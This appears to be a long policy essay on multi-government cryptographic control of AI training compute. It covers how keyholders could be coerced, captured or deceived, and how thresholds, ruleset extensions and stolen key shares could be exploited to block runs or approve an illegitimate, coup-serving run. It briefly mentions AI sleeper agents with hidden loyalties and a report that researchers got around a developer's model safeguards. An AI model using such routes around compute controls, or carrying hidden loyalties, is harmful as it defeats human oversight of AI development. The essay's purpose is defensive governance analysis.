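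China is still pressuring Japan. On 7 November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could justify sending Japanese forces. China has since banned Japanese seafood, warned its tourists to stay away and restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It announced export restrictions in January without specifying which goods they covered (Chavez, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, 2026). Supplies of tungsten and of rare earths for magnets had stopped by June, according to *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (The Straits Times, 2026).

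China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell by 98% in the first nine months of 2026, from 887 tonnes to 18 (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026). *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations*, which reports these figures, found the two governments still at odds after a year. In November, a group of twelve experts, including a former deputy head of Japan's national security secretariat, warned that the Japanese government might have to ration rare earths among companies if China's export curbs continued (유, 2026, *中 수출 규제 지속 땐 日 경제 비상사태*).

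Japan had faced similar pressure in 2010, when it arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands and China reportedly stopped shipping it rare earths. China supplied more than 90% of Japan's rare earth imports. Japan freed the captain without charge but never gave the apology China demanded. It then spent years looking for other suppliers, but Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports still hurt it.

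### How often coercion works

In the best-known count of sanctions, published in 1985, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott judged 36% of 103 cases successful. Later editions lowered this to 34%, according to the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness*. Robert Pape re-examined the cases in 1997 and argued that sanctions alone had worked in fewer than 5%, largely because many of the supposed successes owed more to military force. A CSIS newsletter gives similar success rates of 34% when states combine sanctions with other coercive tools and under 5% when they rely on sanctions alone.

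Studies of Chinese coercion also find limited success. Sando (2023), in *Data Shows China's Coercive Diplomacy Isn't Working*, reports that the think tank Doublethink Lab found little sign that Chinese pressure makes countries adopt policies China likes. Reynolds and Goodman call five of their eight cases a loss or a mixed loss for China overall. China does better on immediate results, which they rate separately from long-term ones. It lost outright only against Australia and Lithuania, and got at least part of what it wanted in the other six cases.

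When a government is coerced over a compute key, the immediate result matters more than the long-term effects. South Korea could back away from its promises under a new president, but nobody can withdraw approval from a training run that has finished. If a rival wants to delay a run by six months, coercion can achieve that even if the keyholder resents it for the next ten years.

If an attacker threatens all eight allies in a nine-member scheme, and each yields independently with the same probability, the binomial formula gives the following results. In the last column, the attacker is the host, which signs for itself and needs five more signatures.

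| Chance that each ally yields | Run blocked, all nine must sign | Run blocked, six of nine must sign | Host gets its approvals, six of nine must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.04% | 0.002% |
| 34% | 96% | 27% | 9% |

In the earlier example, an attempt to steal five allied keys had a one in 900,000 chance of success. At the higher rate in this table, the host's leader has about a one in eleven chance of succeeding by threatening the allies. The allies are unlikely to decide independently, though. If two give in, the others may see less point in resisting, or they may become suspicious and refuse.

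The historical rates are also only a rough guide. Reynolds and Goodman chose their cases for variety, so their results can't be read as a success rate. They also left out threats that China never carried out, which biases the record towards failure because a government that gives in to a private warning is not sanctioned and so is not counted.

Past attackers also held back. Reynolds and Goodman cite research suggesting that sanctions start to have an effect when they cost the target about 2% of national income, and none of the eight campaigns came close. China spared goods it needed, such as iron ore, and let Samsung go ahead with a $7 billion investment during the THAAD dispute. It might accept much higher costs to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. Wu and Lo find in *The Threat of China's Economic Coercion* that success depends partly on how easily the target can find other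 markets. Wine exporters can look for other buyers, but Japan has few alternative sources for some rare earths.

### A quiet refusal

In these cases, governments mostly conceded by promising not to do something. South Korea kept its THAAD battery but agreed not to add more, and Mongolia indicated after another visit by the Dalai Lama in 2016 that it would not invite him again. Governments refused demands to reverse public decisions, such as the choice of name for the office in Vilnius.

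A demand to withhold a signature is closer to the kind that governments accept, because a minister can tell the other keyholders that the experts need another month, without reversing a decision. China has given similar excuses for its sanctions, blaming pests in Philippine bananas and Canadian canola.

Secrecy also removes some of the usual reasons to resist. Schelling points out that a government can make itself harder to coerce by staking its reputation on a position, but this works only if the public knows the position and the outcome. Voters would probably know neither, because requests to approve training runs would contain commercial and military secrets. The Diplomat's *China’s Coercion Is Most Effective Against Poorer Countries* (2023) argues that in democracies with independent media, Chinese pressure tends to turn the public against China, as it did in South Korea. If the pressure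 stayed secret, there would be no such backlash.

The approval threshold partly makes up for this. When six of nine governments must approve, one government that asks for another month doesn't stop anything. An attacker has to coerce four to block approval, and four simultaneous requests for more time would look strange.

A forced signature is harder to disguise, because the government has to approve a run that its own experts believe breaks the rules, and the signature stays on record. Conceding is therefore riskier for the government, and an attacker may have to provide a false description of the run that the minister can later cite to justify signing.

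### Governments that serve an adversary

In political capture, the people in charge of the government already help the adversary, so nobody needs to threaten the government. Background checks on the custodians are useless against this, since the minister who receives the vetting reports may be helping the adversary. Political capture differs from an ally withholding consent for its own gain because the adversary benefits instead.

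A related problem is an allied minister passing confidential discussions to an adversary, and Hungary is the best-documented recent example. On 21 March 2026 the Washington Post reported, citing European security officials, that Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, had for years phoned his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov, during breaks in EU meetings to tell him what was being discussed. The Hungarian government denied it (Wakulska, 2026, *Hungarian minister shared EU confidential information with Russia for years*).

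Journalists then published recordings. European Pravda's *Hungary's Szijjártó worked for Russia on Lavrov's instructions* (2026) recounts a call on 30 August 2024 in which Lavrov reminded Szijjártó of a promise to help remove the sister of the Russian oligarch Alisher Usmanov from the EU's sanctions list. In the same call, Szijjártó described the previous day's meeting of EU foreign ministers, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. Euronews (2026) reported that a transcript from 14 December 2023 shows he left an EU summit to brief Lavrov on the debate over membership talks with Ukraine. He also offered to send Lavrov EU documents through Hungary's embassy in Moscow, according to Roonemaa, Ber and colleagues (2026).

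The EU sanctions list works much like an operating licence that needs every keyholder's signature. It lapses unless all member states renew it every six months. In March 2025 Hungary held up the renewal until the others agreed to drop several names, including Usmanov's sister.

The European Commission said that Szijjártó had already received a warning about confidentiality, according to European Pravda's *EU says it urged Hungary's Szijjártó not to disclose confidential discussions* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *EU sidelines Hungary in closed-door meetings as diplomats cite suspected Kremlin back-channel*, citing Politico's interviews with five diplomats and officials, reports that officials had begun to limit the confidential material sent to Hungary and to hold sensitive talks in smaller groups. But they could not curtail Hungary's role in formal decisions, according to diplomats cited in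 Kyiv Independent's *EU fears Hungary channeling talks to Russia*.

Keyholders would find this solution even less satisfactory. They could protect the secrets by no longer sending a suspect government the details of training runs. But that government would still have its key, and it would probably not sign, since it could justify refusing to approve a run it knew nothing about.

The arrangement in Hungary ended when voters removed the governing party, Fidesz, in the election of 12 April 2026. Szijjártó left office in May after more than eleven years as foreign minister. In July the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, confirmed that the authorities were investigating Szijjártó's ties with Russia but gave no details because the files contained state secrets, according to Vesti.az's *В Венгрии начали расследование связей Сийярто с Россией*. Szijjártó gave up his seat in parliament that month to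 join the Chinese carmaker BYD, as HNonline.sk's *Szijjártóa vyšetrujú pre podozrenie zo spolupráce s Ruskom, svoj mandát zložil* (2026) reports. The case shows that an alliance can suspect a member for years and leave its vote intact, although an investigation doesn't establish a crime and the published calls concern diplomacy and sanctions rather than cryptographic keys.

Hungary is not on MacAskill's list, and none of the nine governments on it has a comparable record. But a scheme that starts around 2030 would have to survive many elections in nine countries, and nobody can predict who will govern them all in 2040.

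### When the coercer is the host

Supporters of shared keys can argue that the likely keyholders would be harder to coerce because they are rich and have powerful allies. The evidence partly supports this. The Diplomat finds that China has less leverage over wealthy states, which often sell it things it needs, and Australia held out against Chinese pressure with American backing. But South Korea made concessions despite its alliance with the United States, because a defense guarantee doesn't make up for lost tourism.

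The reply fails if the attacker is the United States. All eight allies on MacAskill's list depend on American military power, although New Zealand's formal ties are looser than the others'. A president who wanted signatures for an illegitimate run could threaten to withdraw the protection that was supposed to make the allies hard to intimidate. Schelling wrote that "deterring an ally and deterring an enemy differ only by degrees", and his example was an American threat to reconsider the defence of Europe if France did not ratify a treaty creating a European army. France rejected the treaty anyway in 1954.

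Other allies gave way to American pressure. In 1956, when Britain was running out of dollars, the United States blocked financial help until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from Egypt. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. American officials warned that this would endanger the whole relationship, and Seoul cancelled the purchase in January 1976. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, to try to gain control of Greenland, but dropped the threat within days.

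The host would also have newer tools, such as cutting allies off from the strongest AI models. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), a doctrine of economic pressure proposed by the Washington think tank CNAS, has chapters on denying technology and on trade coercion.

Some allies could retaliate. A host that threatened the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany would risk its future supply of chips, which raises *C* in the attacker's calculation. The increase may not be enough to deter a leader who needs only one training run. That leader already has the chips for it, and a shortage next year matters little to someone who expects to be in permanent control by then. New Zealand has no such leverage over the host's chip supply.

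A host that needs six of nine signatures, including its own, can pressure the five allies that are easiest to coerce. It doesn't have to threaten the Netherlands if Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Germany are enough. A higher threshold would force it to confront allies that can retaliate, but would also reduce the number of governments a foreign rival has to intimidate to block a decision.

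## How a captured key could block legitimate training

If k of n governments must sign to approve a training run, an attacker needs n − k + 1 captured keys to block a legitimate one. With nine governments, that is one key if all nine must sign and four if six must. How the attacker uses the keys determines how long the stoppage lasts, how suspicious it looks and whether anyone can undo it.

### From a late reply to a destroyed key

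The simplest way to block a training run with a captured key is to refuse approval, but the other governments will ask for reasons, and the refusal stays on the record. Delaying approval gives them less to dispute, and when every key holder must approve, a delay stops the run from going ahead for as long as it lasts.

Letting an operating licence expire does more damage than refusing a single run, because it affects every chip that depends on the licence. A run in progress halts, but developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they would lose time rather than the whole run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that permit a set amount of computation. A very large run would use up such a licence faster than routine work, so the biggest runs would need new signatures most often.

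A kill switch works immediately, but someone has to trigger it, which leaves a signature. In the variant that MacAskill credits to Finnveden, each member can destroy its own fraction of the chips, so the damage is permanent but limited to that fraction.

An attacker can also destroy the key. If every keyholder must sign, the chips could then never receive a full set of signatures again, and an update to replace the lost key might need that key's signature. Some hardware would rule out such an update altogether. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the design with thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip, and notes that hardware controls could require several parties to agree before chips run. According to Ansari, the blocks would store public keys in mask ROM, memory whose contents are permanently fixed at the factory. If those chips needed every keyholder's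 signature and one keyholder destroyed its secret key, their owners would have to buy new chips.

### Sabotage, objection or fault

The host may have no way to tell why a signature is missing. A spy may have hidden the request, a rival may have threatened the cabinet, the government may honestly believe the run is dangerous, or the signing module may have broken. Asking for an explanation doesn't settle the matter, because an honest government might base its objection on secret intelligence it can't share, and a captured one can claim to be doing the same.

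The host can learn something from how often a keyholder causes delays, but only if the attacker is careless. Suppose that an honest keyholder holds up one request in twenty, and that there is a 2% chance that an attacker controls any given keyholder. If the attacker holds up every request, a single delay raises the probability of compromise to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%

and a second delay in a row raises it to 89%. If the attacker holds up only one request in ten, a single delay raises it to just 4%. An attacker who causes delays exactly as often as honest keyholders do gives nothing away, and can still choose to delay the runs that matter most.

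Motives can be unclear even when a government acts openly. On 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon researchers had reportedly got around Anthropic's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive passed their findings to the Treasury secretary. Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, so some people would call the June order retaliation. Rasser takes no position on that and blames the lack of a trusted process for testing security claims.

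If the host mistakes sabotage for an honest objection, the attacker can delay training for as long as they like. But if the host wrongly suspects sabotage and finds a way to train anyway, the allies' keys no longer restrain it. A leader who wanted to train a model for a coup would therefore have a strong incentive to call the allies' refusals sabotage.

### The update cycle

Aarne and Petrie give the most detailed account of how a blocked approval could stop FlexHEG chips, in their design for updating the chips' ruleset. They call the governments that must sign a new ruleset "approvers", and they envision a few major states or blocs in this role, with smaller states perhaps sharing one vote. The manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor when it assembles the device.

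In the basic configuration, all the approvers must sign each new ruleset, and the chips lock down if the old one expires before it is replaced. Each update specifies its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock on the device counts down.

The deadline is meant to make owners update. Without one, a state could quietly delay installing stricter rules until everyone else had, and would then be the only one still able to break them. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of perhaps one month at first, so that the approvers can fix bugs quickly, and longer ones as the software becomes more stable. They would shorten the lifetimes again if AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision. An attacker would then have more deadlines to exploit, at a time when delays would do the most harm.

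Suppose eight of nine governments have signed the next ruleset, the current one expires in two weeks, and the ninth asks for a trade concession before it signs. The others can grant it or let all their chips lock down. Normally the ninth government would lose the use of its own chips too, which limits how much it can demand. Aarne and Petrie worry about an approver that has found a way around the lock on its own chips and so doesn't face that limit. A rival state that has captured an ally's key is in much the same position, but it doesn't need to bypass a lock because its own chips were never part of the scheme.

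### What the remedies give up

Aarne and Petrie's first remedy is to let a smaller group extend the current ruleset. If an extension requires a majority of nine approvers, an attacker must capture five keys instead of one to cause a lockdown.

However, an extension only prolongs the old rules, and one approver can still veto a new version, even one that repairs a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that discovers a flaw, uses it to free large numbers of its own chips from the rules, and then refuses to sign any change. The rules would still bind the other states. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make ruleset agreements unacceptable to many important states.

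Letting a majority extend the rules also weakens honest dissent. An ally with good evidence that the host is preparing a coup can no longer stop the chips by refusing to renew the rules, because five other governments can extend them. Requiring fewer signatures for an extension would weaken dissent further and make it easier to keep old rules in force.

The second remedy is a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of rules that the chips fall back on when the current ruleset expires, instead of locking down completely. It might allow any computation on a small cluster with limited network bandwidth, and some larger workloads that the authorities had already approved, such as running a model that had passed its safety checks. A hospital could then keep using an approved model while the governments argued, and an attacker with a captured key could threaten less disruption.

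A baseline ruleset would not restart a blocked training run, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. Nobody could withdraw the permissions it grants, so the chips would keep running an approved model even if investigators later found a secret loyalty in it. Better algorithms could eventually make even the small computations it permits dangerous. Aarne and Petrie also expect a baseline ruleset to be very difficult to build into early versions of the hardware.

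Another proposal is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Owners never have to install an update and existing permissions don't expire, so no one can use a captured key to revoke them. The keyholders could start by banning all large workloads, then add exceptions for particular kinds as they became convinced those were safe. But they could not tighten the rules when they discovered a new danger, or force anyone to install a security fix. A frontier training run would probably need a new exception, and if that required every signature, one captured key could still block it.

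Aarne and Petrie also make a case for keeping the veto. AI development affects the whole world and might threaten humanity's survival, so one could argue that it should require the consent of all major stakeholders. They think the veto would be most workable if it covered only the chips used for research and development. Chips that run finished models could fall back on a baseline ruleset, so a refusal would stop new training but leave existing services running.

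This is a good argument for requiring governments' consent, but a captured key can block a run the government would have consented to. The argument also works better for a worldwide agreement than for an alliance. If the lock covers every country's frontier chips, a veto makes everyone wait, which may be what a cautious person wants. If China or another rival is outside the scheme, the veto delays only the members.

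### An election nobody could count

Keyholders have blocked shared-key systems by accident. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a leading professional body for cryptographers, held an online election from 17 October to 16 November 2025. Turner explains in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the voting system encrypted the ballots and that three trustees each held part of the key, all of which were needed to read the result. One trustee had lost their part, so nobody could decrypt the result.

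The association voided the election and held another from 21 November to 20 December, which ended 34 days after the first had closed. It replaced the trustee, wrote clearer procedures and lowered the threshold to two of three.

The original rule required all three trustees so that no two could collude to read the votes, according to the association's explanation, quoted by Schneier (2025) in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. heise online's *WTF* suggests that the cryptographers had considered collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that two trustees can collude under the new rule.

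Suppose each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing a key and a 1% chance of being dishonest. Requiring any two of the three keys instead of all three cuts the chance of a lockout from about 3% to 0.03%. But it also raises the chance that enough dishonest trustees can read the votes from 0.0001% to about 0.03%.

The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The public election page showed that one trustee's part was missing, so anyone could confirm why the count had failed. But the page would have looked the same if a trustee had destroyed a key on purpose. The association could recover because its members could vote again, but a trained model is harder to replace. Under MacAskill's plan, if four of the nine founding members lost or destroyed their parts of the finished model, it would stay locked permanently unless someone had another copy.

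### The internet's root key in 2020

The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is a more reassuring example. Computers can check that an address is genuine by following a chain of signatures back to a single root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, uses this key at a ceremony held about every three months. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that security experts from around the world help to unlock the key, and participants produce three months of signatures in advance. The experts live far apart by design, to reduce the risk that they collude.

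In February 2020, a broken lock on a safe delayed a root key signing key ceremony by about four days, though nobody had refused to take part or lost a key. IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies, reported in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that a security mechanism on one of the safes in El Segundo, California, was found to be faulty the day before the ceremony. IANA postponed the ceremony but expected no interruption of service because it had a complete replica of the site in Virginia. The Register (2020) reports that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock. On 15 February, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and the ceremony would begin that night.

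The next ceremony, planned for 23 April in Virginia, needed at least three of the site's seven outside experts, and pandemic travel restrictions had made it doubtful that three could get there. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) sets out the fallbacks. The first relied on the three experts who lived in the United States, which left no spare if one fell ill. If that could not happen by 8 May, a minimal staff near Los Angeles would hold the ceremony without the required experts in the room. If that had not happened by 19 June, the last resort was to stop signing and ask network operators around the world to stop checking signatures. If ICANN did none of this, the existing signatures would expire in July and websites would become unreachable on a large scale.

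ICANN held the ceremony on the planned date, but in California and with only a few staff. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four of the experts sent the staff the keys to their safe deposit boxes and let them act as surrogates. ICANN planned to produce nine months of signatures instead of three. It had first intended to produce six months' worth but changed this after community feedback, according to ICANN committee minutes. Pavez (2020), ICANN's cryptographic key manager, announced that the following ceremony would take place on 11 February 2021 with seven local staff and again cover nine months.

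ICANN kept the system working by relaxing some of its protections. The experts, who were there partly to check the staff, gave the staff their keys. ICANN also stored months of signatures in advance, which made another missed ceremony less dangerous but left more signatures for a thief to steal. In June workshop slides, IANA (2020) wrote that spreading roles around the world to prevent collusion is "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat".

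Everyone involved wanted the ceremony to succeed, and one organisation had the authority to change the procedure. Allies sharing control of AI compute would have to decide in advance whether the host could use a similar emergency procedure. A leader planning a coup might invent an emergency to use that procedure and run the chips without the allies. But without an emergency procedure, if every ally had to approve each licence renewal, a broken safe in one capital could stop all renewals until someone opened it.

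### What a delay costs

The harm a block does depends mostly on how fast rivals are progressing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If rivals keep up that pace during a block of *d* months, their models' time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/3.6).

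| Length of block | Doublings during the block | Rivals' time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 0.16 | 1.1 times as long |
| 1 month | 0.28 | 1.2 times as long |
| 3 months | 0.83 | 1.8 times as long |
| 6 months | 1.67 | 3.2 times as long |

A three-month block therefore means losing most of one doubling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the loss would still be between about 0.76 and 0.93 of a doubling. The time horizons were much less certain, but this calculation doesn't depend on them.

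The table probably overstates the blocked developer's loss, because it assumes that the developer makes no progress during the block. If the keyholders have blocked only one run, the developer can still test ideas on smaller models, prepare data and start a better-designed run once the block ends. If a lapsed licence stops all its chips, the loss would be closer to the table's figures. The loss could also exceed those figures, because AI already does part of the work of developing new AI, and a developer without the latest model might progress more slowly after the block.

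A host with a large lead can tolerate more delay. If it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, one three-month block halves the lead and a second eliminates it. If it is only two months ahead, one three-month block puts it behind.

The expected delay also depends on how likely a block is. In the earlier example, with one careless ally among nine keyholders, the chance of a wrongful block was 32% if all nine had to sign and 0.009% if only six did. If each block lasts three months, the expected delay per decision is about 29 days under unanimity and about twelve minutes at six of nine. But if a rival threatens all eight allies and each has a 34% chance of giving in, the chance of a block at six of nine rises to 27% and the expected delay to about 25 days.

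No government has blocked a frontier training run this way, so the June 2026 order is the nearest real example of a sudden stop. It came from the developer's own government and concerned the use of finished models, not training. Its ban on foreign users covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Rasser notes that an Anthropic customer filed the first lawsuit on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal powers. Courts would be less able to help a developer blocked by a foreign keyholder, because an American judge can't make a foreign cabinet sign off on a training run, though one can overturn a Commerce Department order.

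## How a captured key could help approve an illegitimate run

A rival state gains whenever the host's AI programme slows down, so it has an obvious reason to block training runs. It has much less reason to help an illegitimate run go ahead, because the finished model would sit in the host's data centres, and whoever controlled those would decide how to use it.

The exceptions mostly involve a rival that could share in the result. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking the rules on training requires tampering with many chips, whereas stealing a powerful model may require tampering with only one. A foreign service that had compromised one chip could let the host pay for a dangerous run and then copy the model. It might also have people inside the project who could give the model a hidden loyalty. A rival whose own chips came under the same rules might want the rules loosened for everyone. A service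 that had captured a key but had no use for it could conceivably sell a signature to someone in the host country.

A captured key is more likely to benefit a faction in the host country. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought expect an AI-enabled coup to come from the leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials. They consider secret loyalties a greater danger from project leaders than from foreign adversaries. Under a six-of-nine threshold, a president who controls both the data centres and the host's signature needs only five more signatures, while a chief executive who controls only the data centres needs all six, including the host's.

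Davidson and colleagues think a coup leader would probably start with a more moderate aim than seizing power, perhaps preventing a catastrophe, and might consider going further only when a clear opportunity appeared. How hard it is to get the last few signatures therefore matters even if nobody is plotting today. If collecting them would take years of espionage, a potential leader may never seriously consider a coup.

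### Finding the cheapest signatures

A faction could combine several ways of getting signatures. In the earlier example of a close vote, a president who has won over four allies needs to steal or buy only one more signature. Some of the four might approve almost anything the host sends them, while others might believe a false description of the run or give in to pressure.

Stealing a signature or bribing an official helps an attacker most when the government would otherwise have refused to approve the run. The best target is therefore a sceptical ally with poor security.

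The faction also doesn't need to collect all the signatures at once. A signature stays valid until the keys are changed, or until the key or the document reaches an expiry date that the chips check. A spy with access to a signing terminal for one afternoon could get a prepared approval signed, and the faction could keep it until it had five more signatures on the same document.

Secret sharing is more exposed to slow theft, because a share works until somebody replaces it. In the project MacAskill sketched, any six of the nine members' shares unlock the finished model. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing any given member's share, the thefts are independent, and nobody replaces the shares. After *T* years the thief holds each share with probability 1 − 0.99ᵀ. The chance of holding at least six is one in 12 billion after one year, one in 20,000 after ten and one in 540 after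 twenty.

The chance rises so steeply because the thief needs six successes, each of which becomes more likely with time. While the chance of each is small, doubling the time multiplies the overall chance by nearly 2⁶, or 64. The thief also needs a copy of the encrypted model, but a faction that runs the data centres could probably make one. Replacing the shares afterwards wouldn't help if the thief had kept that copy and six of the old shares.

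### When one signature is enough

Some designs let an attacker avoid the main threshold. Aarne and Petrie favour a version of the operating licence that needs a signature from only one of a set of major states. An attacker with a captured key could not use a licence to approve a run that the rules forbid, because a licence does not override the ruleset. However, the attacker could use the key to interfere with a remedy for what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem".

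A government that wanted a secret data centre could report a shipment of chips as lost. The other governments could not tell whether the loss was real, but they could refuse to license those chips. Refusing would do no harm if the chips really were lost, and would stop them working if they were in a hidden building. This works only if every possible issuer refuses. A spy in one signing office could keep the missing chips running, and if the host government could issue licences, it could license them itself.

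The host's other way around the threshold is the secret extension described earlier, in which a state agrees to stricter rules but keeps some of its chips on the old ones. If any one government can sign an extension, the host doesn't need a captured key. If five of nine must sign, it needs four other signatures, which it might not have to forge. Allies could extend the old rules by three months in good faith because negotiations were going slowly, then agree on new rules a week later. A host that kept the extension could use it on any chips that had not yet installed the new rules.

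Aarne and Petrie suggest two remedies besides a higher threshold. Chips could report remotely which ruleset they are using and refuse to go back to an older one, though a state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and so could not report. Alternatively, each government's signing key could be kept in a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting documents. That would restrain a minister or a spy who used the device, but not a thief who had copied the key. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

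### Nine keys with fewer than nine owners

Thieves have already beaten a system that required five of nine signatures. Ronin is a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, that Sky Mavis ran for players of its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which released funds when five of nine computers called validators had signed the withdrawal. On 23 March 2022 somebody used five validators' signatures to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, both digital currencies, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). UPI (2022) reports that the FBI put the theft at $620 million and held North Korean hackers responsible.

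The threshold was meant to stop a single break-in from emptying the bridge. But Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators. The attackers deceived one of its employees and got into the company's systems, which gave them four of the five signatures they needed. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, they got the fifth through a permission dating from November 2021, when a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so three months later anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could still produce five signatures.

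Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network, and it didn't want them to block withdrawals by accident. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. The attackers could not have met that with five keys, but any two validators that stopped working could now halt withdrawals. The company also blamed the small number of validators and planned to have 21 within months and eventually more than 100. The extra validators would help only if different people controlled them, and not if one company could sign for more than half.

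Allied governments could lose their independence in the same way, by accepting help. A small keyholder that was short of trained staff might ask a larger one to run its signing office for a few months, or let the host's engineers maintain its equipment remotely. The arrangement would look sensible at the time, but the access could continue after it ended. An inspector would still count nine keys, but the real threshold would be the smallest number of organisations an attacker needed to control to produce six signatures.

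Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed the theft for six days, because the withdrawals carried the required signatures and the company had no proper system for spotting large ones. It found out when a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. An illegitimate training run wouldn't take anyone's money, so there might be no such complaint to expose it. Sky Mavis could also promise its users a full refund from its own assets and new investment, but the harm from a coup can't be repaired that way.

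### Signers who approve something else

The attackers who robbed Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, didn't need to steal any signing keys, because authorised signers approved the transfer. The exchange lost approximately $1.5 billion on or about 21 February 2025, in a theft that the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes to North Korea. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, call it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. The money was in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline (Communications of the ACM, *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*), and any transfer needed approval from at least three authorised signers.

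Bybit's signers reviewed transfers on a web page run by an outside supplier. The attackers had compromised the computer of one of the supplier's developers and altered the page, which still worked normally for everybody else. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that employees realised something was wrong only after the money had moved.

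Bybit's three signers all relied on the same page, so they did not provide the three separate checks Bybit had assumed. Requiring thirty signers would not have helped if all thirty had used that page. A signer's own device could offer a second view of the request, but Rivas and colleagues found that the important parts would have been very hard for a person to read. They add that Bybit had approved a similar, legitimate transaction in January, so even a careful signer might have found nothing odd about this one.

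The attackers asked for control of the wallet, which let them take everything in it. The equivalent for AI compute would be an update that changes the list of signers or lowers the threshold. A faction that could deceive the keyholders only once would do better to ask for such an update than for approval of a single training run.

Engineers can build a better display, but showing a signer what a training run is for is much harder, because the host could accurately describe the code, the data and the amount of computation and still conceal the purpose. Forethought points out that researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents", which hide their true goals until they can act on them. If a chief executive had AI systems insert a hidden loyalty without telling anyone, the engineers who answered the allies' questions would unknowingly give false answers.

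Davidson and colleagues expect secret loyalties to be hardest to detect when the AI project is far ahead of the bodies that oversee it. Keyholders would normally be far behind, because the host would have the strongest models and the people who understood them. A smaller ally might rely on an assessment by, say, Britain or a joint committee instead of reviewing the run itself.

Relying on a shared assessment gives up most of the protection the threshold offers. Suppose each review has a 90% chance of exposing a false description, and the host needs five of its eight allies to believe it. If all eight review it independently, the chance that at least five miss the lie is about 0.04%. If all eight rely on a single review, the chance is 10%. In practice, an ally that spotted the lie would probably warn the others, which would make separate reviews even more effective.

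An attacker could therefore gain more from a corrupt reviewer than from a corrupt custodian. The custodian can supply one government's signature, but a reviewer whom several governments trust can get all of them to sign. Those governments would find no forgery when they later checked their records, because the signatures would be genuine.

### Equipment from an ally

The Ronin and Bybit thieves were outsiders who exploited something the keyholders shared. The host could also arrange to supply whatever the keyholders share, as the United States once did with cipher machines.

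Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral and good at engineering. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, trace American influence over the company to 1951, when its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his most sophisticated machines only to countries that the United States approved. Dobson's *Operation Rubicon* (2020) recounts how the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company on 4 June 1970.

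The machines produced ciphers that looked strong but were weaker than the buyers believed. They did not secretly transmit their keys, so American and German codebreakers still had to intercept the messages and decipher them. But the codebreakers knew how the machines worked and had far more computing power than most of the customers. By the early 1980s, according to Dover and Aldrich, Crypto AG's machines accounted for more than half the intelligence gathered by one of the NSA's three main groups, which covered most of the world outside the Soviet Union and Asia.

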